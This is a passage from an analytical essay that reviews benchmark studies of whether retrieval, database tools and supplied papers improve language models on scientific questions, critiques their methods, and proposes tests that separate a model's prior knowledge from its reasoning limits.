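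The SciBench results are harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that its problems require applying established scientific relations, and that LKM helps because it stores those relations explicitly. This might account for the 2.3-point gap between LKM and the commercial service, but not for the 10.9 points that GPT-5.4 gained from arXiv, since research papers seldom explain how to solve undergraduate problems. It is also odd that arXiv helped as much as the whole web, where worked solutions to textbook problems are common. Adding any text may have made the model work longer, or write its answers in a form that the grader accepted more often. A control with irrelevant text of the same length, like the neutral documents that Pagadala and colleagues used, would test this.

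### Finding papers and presenting them

If LKM has an advantage over the commercial service, it probably doesn't come from finding better papers. In a separate test with 244 literature searches, Huang and colleagues scored each ranked list from 0 to 100, with more credit for relevant papers near the top. LKM's best version scored 22.2 on the first five results, and the commercial service scored 21.4. Over the first 20 results, they scored 20.9 and 19.3. These differences are small, and both found only a modest share of what a perfect search would have returned.

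The form in which a model receives a paper may matter more. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write long answers to research questions from the same ten papers, with and without LKM's breakdown of the reasoning in the top three. They measured citation F1, which combines how often a citation supports the statement it accompanies with how often statements have the support they need. The breakdown raised it by 5.3 points on one set of 100 questions and by 5.1 on another of 108. Because the papers were the same, finding different sources can't explain the improvement. Citation F1 covers only citations, so an answer can score well and still be incomplete or wrong.

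Finding more evidence is not always better for a model that reads only the first few results. In a test on 279 scientific claims, LKM and an older retriever released with the test could each return up to 50 papers per claim. LKM found 818 of the 1,125 known cases in which a paper supported or contradicted a claim, while the older retriever found 443. But the older retriever found at least one relevant paper for 90% of the claims, against 85% for LKM, and tended to rank the first relevant paper higher. LKM would therefore suit a system that reads all 50 papers, but the older retriever might be better for one that opens only the top result.

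LKM can also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues checked 3,904 extracted items from 100 papers against the originals and confirmed that 0.97% contained something the paper didn't support, such as a correct number attached to the wrong object. They didn't measure how much the extraction left out, and they warn that it may miss some evidence in figures, tables and equations. The paper itself may be the better source for a question that depends on one value in a table.

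### Bibliographic databases against raw web search

The gap between sources can be much wider when the task depends on specific records. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the value of 300 published papers, 50 each from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. Each model was given a paper's title, abstract and identifier, and scored the paper from 0 to 100 overall and on each of seven dimensions.

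The correct scores come from a formula, not from expert readers. Citations make up 29.5% of the weight, the standing of the journal 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. The rest goes to measures of how broad, new and disruptive the work is, which Gao and colleagues calculated from references, topics and later citations. One of the papers, from 1998, describes how to cool trapped atoms with a radio-frequency field, and its correct overall score is 46.36. A physicist could form an opinion of the idea from the abstract, but the abstract doesn't show how many later papers cited it.

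Each model worked in four conditions: from memory, with its provider's web search, with nine tools that query bibliographic databases, and with both the tools and web search. The tools return records such as citation count, journal name, reference list and authors' countries. The table gives each model a score out of 100, based on the total error in its overall scores relative to the total of the correct scores. A higher number means a smaller error.

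| Model | Memory only | Web search | Database tools | Tools and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.1 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 23.2 | 20.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.1 | 21.1 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27.6 | 32.7 | 47.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
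| Kimi-K3 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 28.0 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.2 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

Web search changed the average score by less than one point, while the database tools raised it by 12 points. Gao and colleagues think that web results distract the models by mixing useful information with noise. Another, simpler explanation is that the database tools supply many of the formula's inputs directly, because they query the same databases that provided the data for the correct scores. A web search might find the paper's page on a publisher's site, perhaps with a different citation count, but it is unlikely to return anything about how rare the paper's keywords are. The experiment is good evidence that a database helps when the answer depends on what the database records, but much weaker evidence that databases beat web search on scientific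 questions in general.

The tools did more to correct the overall level of the models' ratings than to improve their judgment of ideas. Working from memory, the models tended to rate papers too highly, and real citation counts brought the ratings down. On the three dimensions closest to originality (conceptual innovation, semantic novelty and disruptiveness), the models' scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones in any condition. The gain from the tools is much smaller under a second scoring method that gives weight to such correlations. Qwen3.8-Max rose from 21.1 to 28.0 under that method, compared with 28.1 to 51.8 in the table.

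GPT-5.6 Sol is the main exception, since it did worse with the tools than from memory. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a real difference between models because all 300 runs finished without a technical error, but that conclusion seems premature. They had set the model to high reasoning effort but switched that setting off for the tool runs, where it caused errors, so the comparison changed the model's effort as well as its sources. The model may also have returned zeros for many papers in the tool condition. Its ratings there were too low by 20 points on average, with a median error of 100%, and a rating that is too low can be 100% wrong only if it is zero. Many zeros would suggest trouble filling in the answer more than a low rating of the research. Reading a few dozen transcripts would probably settle the question.

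The other exceptions are milder. Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly improved with any source. With web search it produced a usable answer for only 113 of the 300 papers, and its score covers only those, so it isn't comparable with its other three scores. The tools added only about four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best score from memory, and web search lowered its score by nearly seven. Adding web search to the tools made little difference for the Qwen models, helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, and hurt Claude Fable 5. Some of Fable 5's requests failed, and Gao and colleagues dropped those papers from its averages, leaving between 269 and 291 depending on the condition, so part of its gain could come from the change in papers.

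The subject also made a large difference. With the tools, Qwen3.8-Max's ratings correlated at 0.78 with the correct ratings for physics papers, compared with 0.31 for medicine. Physics had a specialist database, NASA ADS, while the other subjects relied on OpenAlex. Gao and colleagues also derived the weights in their formula from physics papers alone. The database, the weights and the models' training could each favor physics.

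### A library chosen by experts

A small collection of good sources might serve a scientist better than the whole web, even if the web contains everything in the collection. Researchers from Google, Cornell and Harvard tested this idea on high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists have argued for decades over competing theories. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) describes the design and main results.

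Twelve experts chose 15 review articles, which together cited roughly 3,300 other works. The researchers used Google's Gemini to separate the experimental papers from the theoretical ones, then built a library of 1,726 sources from the experimental papers and the reviews. Two systems answered from this library: NotebookLM, a Google product that works from documents the user supplies, and a retrieval system the team built. The other four systems, GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had access to the open web.

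The experts wrote 67 questions. Some had a definite answer, such as the level of doping at which a particular electronic transition occurs in one compound. Others required weighing evidence, such as whether a certain theory explains the behavior of the whole class of materials. The experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for qualities such as balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

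NotebookLM had the highest overall score, followed by the team's own system. It also scored highest on evidence, but its answers were the least concise. The systems that relied on the open web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. The library may have helped prevent this, because it left out the theoretical papers and covered them only through the reviews that discussed them. Gemini, which had web access, still ranked in the top three for both balance and completeness.

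The result supports curated sources less strongly than the ranking suggests, because each system used a different model to answer. NotebookLM may have done well because of its library, its underlying model or Google's instructions to it. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), the research paper on the test, includes the prompt for the team's own system, which told the model to act as a superconductivity expert that "provides different points of view in the literature". The experts graded answers partly on balance, so some of that system's lead could come from its prompt, unless the other products had a similar instruction.

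The test also didn't run the models without sources, so it can't show how much either kind of source improved the answers. It compares complete products as they stood in December 2024, and all of those models are now far behind the best ones. Venugopalan and Kim report that the systems often failed to recognize that later work had disproved a hypothesis, and that they missed relevant papers that used different words from the question. Newer models may do better on both. Testing one current model under the same instructions with no sources, with the 1,726 documents, and with the open web would show how much of the advantage came from the library.

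## Tasks on which search adds little

Retrieval raised GPT-5.4's score by up to 15 points on the college-level problems that Huang and colleagues used, but by only about one point on a set of nuclear fusion questions. A gain that small can mean the model already knew what the search returned. It can also mean the score is limited by something other than knowledge, such as calculation or judgment, and the model would fail even with every relevant paper in its input.

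The reason search added little affects whether the result applies elsewhere. If the model already knew the material, search may still help a smaller model, or the same model on newer findings. If the difficulty is in the calculation, search probably won't help in those cases either.

Both explanations can apply to the same test. If a model misses 40 of 100 questions without search and search corrects none of them, its existing knowledge explains the 60 correct answers but not why search failed to help with the other 40.

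### Knowledge the model already has

The 250 fusion questions come from *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* and were all written by specialists. They concern inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another driver compresses a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until it ignites. One question is multiple choice, and the rest ask for an explanation, a derivation, an equation or a number.

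GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, answered the questions closed-book and then with evidence from each of two research agents, URSA and Open Deep Research. Three language models graded the answers out of 100 and gave at most 40 to any answer with a serious physics error.

| Model | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
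| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

GPT-5.4 had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. Retrieval recovered a little over a fifth of the points Gemma 4 had lost. At the same rate, GPT-5.4 would have gained about 8 points, but it gained at most 1.3. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 already knew most of what the agents found, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

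GPT-5.4's gain was not statistically significant, but retrieval could still have helped it by several points if the uncertainty is as large as in the comparison of the two agents on Gemma 4, almost 5 points either way. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, but this probably had little effect on the gain, because it graded the answers from every condition without being told which model had written them.

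Even with retrieval, GPT-5.4 lost more than a third of the points, which existing knowledge can't explain. In the closed-book test, it did worst on numerical calculations, scoring 55.3, compared with 67.8 for writing down the right equation. The judges found serious errors in more than half of each model's numerical answers.

The same paper includes weak evidence that more knowledge does little for these calculations. Its researchers trained an older open model further on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on worked questions. The resulting model, Prospero, improved by 18.4 points on qualitative questions but only 4.4 on numerical ones. Most of the worked questions covered general mathematics and science, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is consistent with the idea that knowing more about fusion helps a model more with explaining the physics than with calculating.

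*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested search on much longer tasks. The 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, forecasting a storm surge and locating a series of earthquakes. Models have 4 to 18 hours for each task, and software scores the finished product on cases the model never saw. Each of five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. The search tool covered a frozen copy of the web from October 1, 2026.

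Offering search raised the average score by 0.003 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018) on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result. But the models searched in only 13% of the runs where they could. If search affects only those runs, its average effect in them is the overall effect divided by 0.13, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.14. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit or loss from searching.

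Cole and colleagues closed most of this gap with a follow-up experiment in which they told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol to research earlier work before writing any code. On five tasks, the models searched in 79 of 80 runs but scored the same as in runs with a matching instruction and no web access (difference 0.000, interval ±0.035). Because there were only five tasks, a more cautious calculation would widen the interval to about ±0.05, which still rules out a large average benefit for these two models on these tasks.

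Search may have added little because the models could often produce the same ideas without it. Cole and colleagues reviewed the logs of 363 runs in which a model had used the web and found 180 retrieved ideas that reached the final product. Of these, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without web access. This is more direct evidence of existing knowledge than the fusion study provides, because it compares the ideas themselves and not just the scores. But an idea that appears in one offline run may be missing from others, so search could still make a model more likely to produce it.

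Much of what the models did learn from the web was minor. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had already planned how to speed up a program for a graphics chip. It looked up the exact syntax of one instruction and had a faster working version nine minutes later. The reviewers judged that retrieved material helped in 72 runs and hurt in none, although in three other runs the models spent at least two hours on ideas from the web that they later abandoned. These are judgments because the reviewers couldn't see how the same run would have gone without the search.

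Cole and colleagues conclude that, on these tasks, adapting known methods is harder than finding them. Their choice of tasks made this result more likely. They accepted a task only if adapting publicly available work still left substantial engineering to do, and none of the public tools they tried scored above 0.259. Search might help much more with ordinary engineering, where a published method often solves most of the problem.

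### Difficulties that knowledge does not remove

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 biomedical research questions that have no settled answer. One is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Because there is no answer key, a language model grades each response against a checklist of five to eight criteria. The criteria cover key facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge, claims to support with evidence and errors to avoid. A response passes if it earns at least half of the weighted points.

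GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, answered 656 of the hardest questions with and without tools for searching ten biomedical sources, such as PubMed and a clinical trial registry. The table shows its score out of 100 on each type of criterion.

| Criterion | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a key fact | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Acknowledge an uncertainty | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Support a claim with evidence | 17.1 | 19.3 |
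| Avoid a specified error | 77.7 | 84.7 |

GLM-5.1 was no better at supporting claims with tools than without them, although tools should help most there. Its main difficulty may have been writing a complete and careful answer. For example, the checklist for the Alzheimer's question requires the answer to acknowledge that no treatment of this kind has entered clinical trials for the disease, and a model can leave that out even after searching the trial registry.

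The comparison is biased against the tools, however, because Jeong selected questions that GLM-5.1 and two other models had all failed with tools. This removed the questions that tools had helped GLM-5.1 pass, while no similar filter applied to its answers without tools. The bias is obvious in a stricter subset of 423 questions. GLM-5.1 solves 19.9% of them without tools but none with tools, because Jeong chose only questions it had failed with tools.

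GLM-5.1 also made no tool calls on 21% of a broad set of questions and 65% of a harder set. Under the evidence criterion, a paper that the model cites from memory could earn credit even if it doesn't support the claim, because the grader receives only the answer and the record of tool calls.

GPT-5.5's results are a fairer test because the model was not used to select the questions. It solved 66.7% of the 657 hardest questions with tools and 60.8% without. Jeong concludes that tools give no measurable advantage, partly because the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. But both scores come from the same questions, so they should be compared using the paired calculation. The gain is about 39 questions, and its 95% confidence interval would exclude zero unless tools changed the result on more than about 400 of the 657. That much change is unlikely, so the tools probably helped GPT-5.5. *OpenBioRQ*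 is better evidence about how GLM-5.1 uses tools than about the value of searching the biomedical literature.

A test in mathematics provides stronger evidence. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write computer-checked proofs in Lean for 341 tasks from 24 textbooks and other advanced sources. The model always received the exact Lean statement to prove and the definitions it depends on. In one condition, it also received the relevant part of the textbook, including the proof in ordinary mathematical language. This is about as good as retrieval can get, because the model doesn't have to search for the source and the source contains the argument.

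Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. The paper reports the individual changes, which makes a paired comparison possible:

| Model | Solved both times | Only with textbook | Only without | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 198 | 6 | 2 | 135 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 126 | 10 | 7 | 198 |

The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.8 percentage points for Opus 5 and from −1.5 to 3.2 for Gemini. These intervals are approximate because there were so few changes, but a large average benefit is very unlikely. Low use of the textbook can't explain the result, because both models opened it in more than 93% of the runs where they had it.

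Arnal and colleagues attribute the result to the models' strong mathematical knowledge. That is plausible for established textbook theorems, but the models still failed 40% to 60% of the tasks. Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in translating the mathematics into Lean. A textbook can rely on definitions and minor results that Lean's library lacks, so the model has to build them. In the proofs by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, this supporting material made up 94% of the necessary code.

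Some other changes to the setup had far larger effects than the textbook. On a sample of 72 tasks, Gemini solved 36 to 38 with all its tools but only 1 when it could not run Lean to check its work. The number GPT-5.6 Sol solved fell from 43 or 44 to 4. Removing the tool for searching Lean's library made almost no difference, though the models could still look through the library's files. More reasoning also helped some models. Gemini solved 136 of the 341 tasks at medium effort and 179 at high effort, a gain of 43, compared with 3 from the textbook.

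The textbook seems to have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, although the average gain was small. Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, a result about the zeros of complex functions, only when it could follow the book's division of the proof into steps. It proved a result in algebra only without the book, using an approach that translated more directly into Lean. With the book, it followed the printed argument and got stuck on two technical steps. Each condition had only one run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

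Forecasting is another task where the relevant literature may not be enough. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions covered whether an advance would happen by a given date, which method would achieve it, how to design a solution and when the result would appear. Without search, GPT-5.4 chose the right method for 79% of the advances after its cutoff, but it answered only 49% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is no better than chance.

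Wu and colleagues tested the models on 500 of the advances without search, with search limited to material from before the models' knowledge cutoff, and with unrestricted search. The improvement from the first condition to the second measures how much background knowledge helps. The further improvement with unrestricted search shows how far the forecasts still fall short of what a model can do with full information.

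For predicted dates, the score is e^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months. An exact answer scores 1, an answer six months off scores 0.55, and one a year off scores 0.30. On advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff, background material raised the model's score by 0.07, and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44.

The result only partly supports Wu and colleagues' inference that good forecasting requires more than access to scientific knowledge and the ability to reason about it. With unrestricted search, a model can find the published paper and read its date, which no forecaster could do in advance. Some of the 0.44 must therefore reflect how unpredictable science is, and better reasoning would not remove that part.

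To find out whether better forecasts were possible, the researchers gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model, and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40%. So GPT-4o probably failed to make full use of the evidence. But the advances had already happened, and some participants may have partly remembered them despite being told to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study has no such comparison for GPT-5.4.

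### When supplied knowledge still helps

A model that gains little from search may still benefit from more knowledge. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* tested this with KRUX, a method that supplies relevant facts directly. One model writes out its reasoning on a question. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, extracts short factual statements from that reasoning, and the model under test receives them along with the question. The questions come from ten existing science tests, including GPQA and SciBench.

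The researchers tested the ordinary released versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 alongside versions they had trained to reason at length on problems in mathematics, other sciences or both. Ordinary versions given the extracted facts could beat reasoning versions without them by 10% or more. The reasoning versions also improved when given the facts, and they consistently outscored ordinary versions that had the same ones.

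Facts from a reasoning version of a model could help even an ordinary version that had already learned them. This complicates the explanation that a model gains little from search because it already has the knowledge, since a model can have learned a fact and still fail to use it when it matters. Most models could probably produce the relation behind the GPQA question about two quantum states, but placing it next to the question shows that it is relevant.

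KRUX gives a model more help than a search engine does. Its facts come from another model's attempt at the same question, so they are selected for relevance and may reveal some of the steps to the answer. A model that searches must first produce the right query. The KRUX results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what retrieval could add for these models than to an estimate of what it usually adds.

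Both model families are far behind today's frontier models. The researchers' best trained version of Qwen2.5 scored only 43% on the full question set, so the extracted facts had a lot of room to improve its score. It is unclear whether current frontier models would gain as much, and later evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 gained 11 to 15 points on SciBench, one of the ten tests behind KRUX, which suggests that a much stronger model can still benefit from supplied text, although the fusion and Lean results suggest that it often doesn't. None of these later experiments supplied selected facts as KRUX does, so they neither confirm nor refute its findings.

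### How to tell the explanations apart

When search adds little to a model's score, an evaluator should first check that the model had a chance to benefit from it. The logs show how often the model searched and whether the results contained anything useful. If it never found the right paper, or if search made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, the small gain is weak evidence of what the model knew or how hard the task was.

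The most informative test is to supply the necessary facts, as DeR2 does, for the questions the model missed. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly closed-book and 122 with search. An expert lists the facts needed for the 80 questions missed closed-book, without the solution steps, and the evaluator adds them to the model's input. If the model now answers 50 of the 80 correctly, it had lacked those facts or failed to recall them, and search had not made up for this. If it answers only 10, most of the misses have another cause.

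This test needs a control for ordinary variation between runs. GLM-5.1 had failed all of Jeong's hardest questions with tools, but solved 26.6% of them when Jeong reran it with tools and a less random setting. In the example, the evaluator should run the 80 questions closed-book a second time. If the model gets 8 right without the facts, the facts account for only 2 of the 10.

An evaluator can check whether the model lacked a fact or didn't think of it by asking for the fact in a separate closed-book question. A model that correctly states how lifetime and energy spread are related, but misses the question about the two quantum states, knows the relation. If it answers correctly once the relation is included in the prompt, the model had failed to recall the relation; otherwise the problem is probably in its reasoning or calculation.

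Running a weaker model on the same questions and documents is an inexpensive way to investigate why search adds little for a stronger one. If the weaker model gains a lot and the stronger one doesn't, as with Gemma 4 (weaker) and GPT-5.4 (stronger), the documents contain useful information that the stronger model probably already has. If neither gains, the documents may be irrelevant or the task may not depend on them.

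Testing a model on questions about results published after its training cutoff can also help explain why search adds little. If search helps with these questions but not with equally difficult ones about older results, the model probably already knew what it needed to answer the older ones. If search helps with neither, even though the model finds and opens the right sources, the task probably requires something the sources don't supply.

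The evaluator can also leave the documents unchanged and give the model a different kind of help. A calculator, code tool or proof checker adds no scientific literature, so a large improvement from one suggests that something other than missing knowledge was limiting the model. In *AutoformBench*, for example, performance collapsed when models could no longer run Lean. Improvements from extra reasoning time are harder to interpret, because a model that reasons for longer also recalls more of what it knows.

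## Why gains depend on whether the model recognises the paper

Search also adds little when the model doesn't find the right paper, and it may find that paper mainly when it already recognises it. If so, search should help greatly on questions whose source paper the model recognises and hardly at all on the rest. That would explain why the same model with the same search tool can gain a lot on one test and almost nothing on another.

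Searches of arXiv found no study that measures the gain from retrieval separately for papers the model recognises and papers it doesn't, so the claim that the gain depends on recognition is an inference. It is based on experiments that measured parts of it, such as how often models can name a paper or how much a paper helps once they have it. Several of these experiments are evidence against the stronger half of the claim, that search hardly helps when the model does not recognise the source.

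To see what the claim predicts, suppose a model answers 200 questions with and without search. In a separate session without tools, it can name the source paper for 80 of them.

| Source paper | Questions | Correct closed-book | Correct with search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80 | 40 | 64 | 30.0 |
| Not recognized | 120 | 36 | 37 | 0.8 |
| All | 200 | 76 | 101 | 12.5 |

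The overall gain of 12.5 points is not typical of either group. Room for improvement doesn't explain why the two groups' gains differ, because the model missed 84 of the unrecognized questions closed-book and only 40 of the recognized ones.

If *r* is the share of questions whose source the model recognizes, and the gains within the two groups stay fixed, then in percentage points

overall gain = 30*r* + 0.83(1 − *r*)

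Here *r* is 0.4, so the gain is 12.5. If the model had recognized only 40 of the 200 sources, *r* would be 0.2 and the gain about 6.7. The gain would be smaller because the questions came from less familiar papers, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the search tool had become half as useful.

Even a split this clear would leave some doubt about whether search helps on unrecognized questions. Suppose search corrected 28 answers and made 4 wrong on recognized questions, but corrected 9 and made 8 wrong on unrecognized ones. The paired calculation gives a 95% interval of about −6 to 8 points for the gain on unrecognized questions, so a modest benefit remains possible. The gain on recognized questions is 29 points larger, with an interval of about 15 to 43.

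### From a title to an answer

The proposed mechanism is that the model connects the question with a paper from its training data, recalls the title or an author, and searches for it. Few other pages contain that title or name, so the paper appears near the top of the results, and the model can find the answer there or confirm a guess. For example, a model that remembers an anatomist's study of the hummingbird's tail can search for the anatomist, while one that doesn't has to try words like "hummingbird", "tail" and "tendon", which match many pages.

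In the formula for the retrieval gain, recognition raises *f*, the chance that search finds a usable source. It can also raise *a*, closed-book accuracy, because a model that remembers the paper may also remember the answer. If *u* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.04, a model that recognises the papers but recalls few of the answers might have *a* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.9, for a gain of 49 points. If it also recalls most of the answers, so that *a* is 0.9, the gain is only about 4 points, roughly the same as for a model that recognises none of the papers, with *a* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1. Recognition therefore increases the gain mainly for papers that a model remembers in part.

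A model can misremember a paper's title. *MagTrace* (2026), which tested a system for tracing findings about magnetic materials through the literature, reports that a model answering from memory often cited titles that matched no real paper. Searching for such a title wastes a query or turns up a different paper.

Finding the paper may not be enough either. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether models can retrieve the earlier papers that inspired a new one. Web search barely changed the share of target papers found, even though the new paper itself, whose reference list contains nearly all the targets, appeared in the web results for 85 of 203 queries. The model presumably didn't open the paper or didn't use its references. In biology, *LABBench2* (2026) reports that web search makes models better at retrieving papers, but that they still struggle to extract information from figures, supplementary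 files and specialized databases. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which measured how accurately models write reference entries, describes a common failure in which the model finds the right paper but fills in the entry from memory.

A model can also find a paper it doesn't recognize. In *TheoremGraph* (2026), models had to supply a citation missing from a passage of mathematics. With unrestricted web search, they could look up an exact quotation from the passage, open the paper it came from and copy the citation. OpenFrontiers tested GPT-6.1-sol on problems whose solutions appeared after its knowledge cutoff, so it could not have remembered the solutions. It still solved far more of these problems on the live web than closed-book, because it could search for the problems themselves. The recognition claim is therefore most plausible for questions that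 hide their source and contain no quotation, named problem or unusual term to search for.

### When the model already has the paper

If recognition matters because it helps a model find the paper, supplying the paper should remove most of the advantage. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports results that fit this prediction. Zyskind asked models whether anyone had studied each of 40 research questions that published papers had answered. In a separate check, without search or supplied papers, the models tried to name the work that answered each question. The table shows how often they correctly judged that someone had studied the question.

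| Model | Answering paper supplied | Paper absent, model could name it | Paper absent, model could not name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 100% of 40 | 92% of 26 | 21% of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% of 40 | 68% of 28 | 25% of 12 |

Supplying the paper raised Astra's accuracy by 79 points on questions whose paper it couldn't name and by 8 points on the others. Sonnet's accuracy rose by at least 67 points when it couldn't name the paper and by about 30 points when it could.

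If the recognition claim is right, search should show the opposite pattern. But a model can learn the most from papers it doesn't remember, so a search tool that reliably found them would help most on questions about those papers. The claim can hold only where search usually fails to find them.

The evidence is indirect, because the groups without recall contain only 14 and 12 questions. The task is also easy once the model has the paper, since it only has to recognise that the paper addresses the question. Supplying a paper could help much less with a derivation or calculation.

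### Searching for facts the model cannot know

*LiveBrowseComp* comes closest to a direct test, although its questions are about general facts rather than science. Its researchers first studied BrowseComp, a set of difficult look-up puzzles, and BrowseComp-Plus, a subset with a fixed library of documents. They then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days.

The table shows the six models that have a score in all four of its conditions. The first two columns come from BrowseComp-Plus and count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The last two columns are averages over four attempts.

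| Model | Closed-book | Search, supporting documents removed | BrowseComp with search | 90-day questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |

The closed-book scores are high for puzzles that are supposed to require search. The models' queries also suggest that they often search for something they have already come up with. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, and in later rounds the share exceeded 60%. The paper also reports that after retrieving a document that supported the answer, each of four models (one of them not in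 the table) used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Models scored 26.1 on average closed-book, but 6.2 when they could search and the supporting documents had been removed. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and abandon correct ones when the search doesn't support them. The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the search prompt that most models received told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed both would give fewer answers from memory when it could search.

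The 90-day questions draw on databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The researchers left out widely reported events and discarded any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. All 11 models in the final test scored below 2% closed-book. With search and a code tool, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, so the tools added at least 26 points for every model. This is strong evidence that search can help considerably even when a model doesn't know the source.

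With search, the same models scored 14 to 36 points higher on BrowseComp than on the new questions, according to the paper's table (its abstract gives 25 to 40). People solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder to search for. But the higher BrowseComp scores don't necessarily mean that search helped more there, because they include answers the models already knew.

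The scores allow a rough comparison of the gains. The closed-book column overstates the average closed-book score because it gives each model four chances, so subtracting it from the BrowseComp score gives a minimum gain. On the 90-day questions, the largest possible gain is the score itself. Five of the six models gained more on BrowseComp than on the 90-day questions, by at least 1 to 11 points depending on the model. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures don't show which gain was larger. Prior knowledge does seem to make search more useful, but these minimum differences are much smaller than the difference between 30 points and 1 in the invented example.

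The 90-day questions mix new facts with older clues, so they are an imperfect stand-in for unrecognised papers. One question leads to monitoring software through an older World Health Organization report and a Canadian company's name. A model may recognise those clues and search from there. A scientific question without any familiar clue could be much harder.

### Testing recognition before search

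To measure the gain separately for papers the model recognises and papers it doesn't, an evaluator first has to test recognition in a fresh session with all tools off. The most direct test is to show the model the question, ask for the source paper's title, authors and year, and compare the reply with the true source.

Asking a model whether it remembers a paper is not enough to establish that it does. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) asked GPT-5.5 whether it remembered the accept-or-reject decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given only the title, it claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the 2025 papers. When it saw the first sentence after the abstract, the figure was 52%. For the 2026 papers, the figures were 7% and 25% respectively, even though those decisions came after its knowledge cutoff. An evaluator can estimate the rate of false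 claims by including some questions whose source the model cannot have seen.

A second test checks whether the model remembers what the paper concluded. For each task in *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) ran two separate sessions without tools. They asked the model for the source and what it remembered of it in one session, and for the most likely answer in the other. A third model call graded both replies against the answer key. This shows whether a model can name the paper, recall its conclusion or solve the problem, and a model may do any one of these without the others.

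Closed-book success is a poor test of recognition, because a model can derive an answer from general knowledge without having seen the paper. Splitting questions by closed-book success also distorts the measured gain, because the model would get some of the questions it missed right on a second try, even without retrieval. It is better to group questions by whether the model names the source and report closed-book accuracy within each group.

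Counting the sources a model names can overstate how many it recognises. Zyskind used an automatic check for recognition on a different set of research ideas and acknowledges that it could count a different or incorrectly named work as recognised. The question may also reveal the source. Claude Fable 5.2 named the sources of 16 tasks in *TwinLab-Bench*, but it could have read two of them in the task text.

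A test that is too strict causes the opposite error. If it missed 20 of the 80 recognised papers in the invented example, the unrecognised group would grow to 140 questions and its apparent gain would rise from 0.8 to 5 points. Asking the model several times and recording partial answers, such as a correct author, would reduce this error.

### Recognizing a paper without knowing its result

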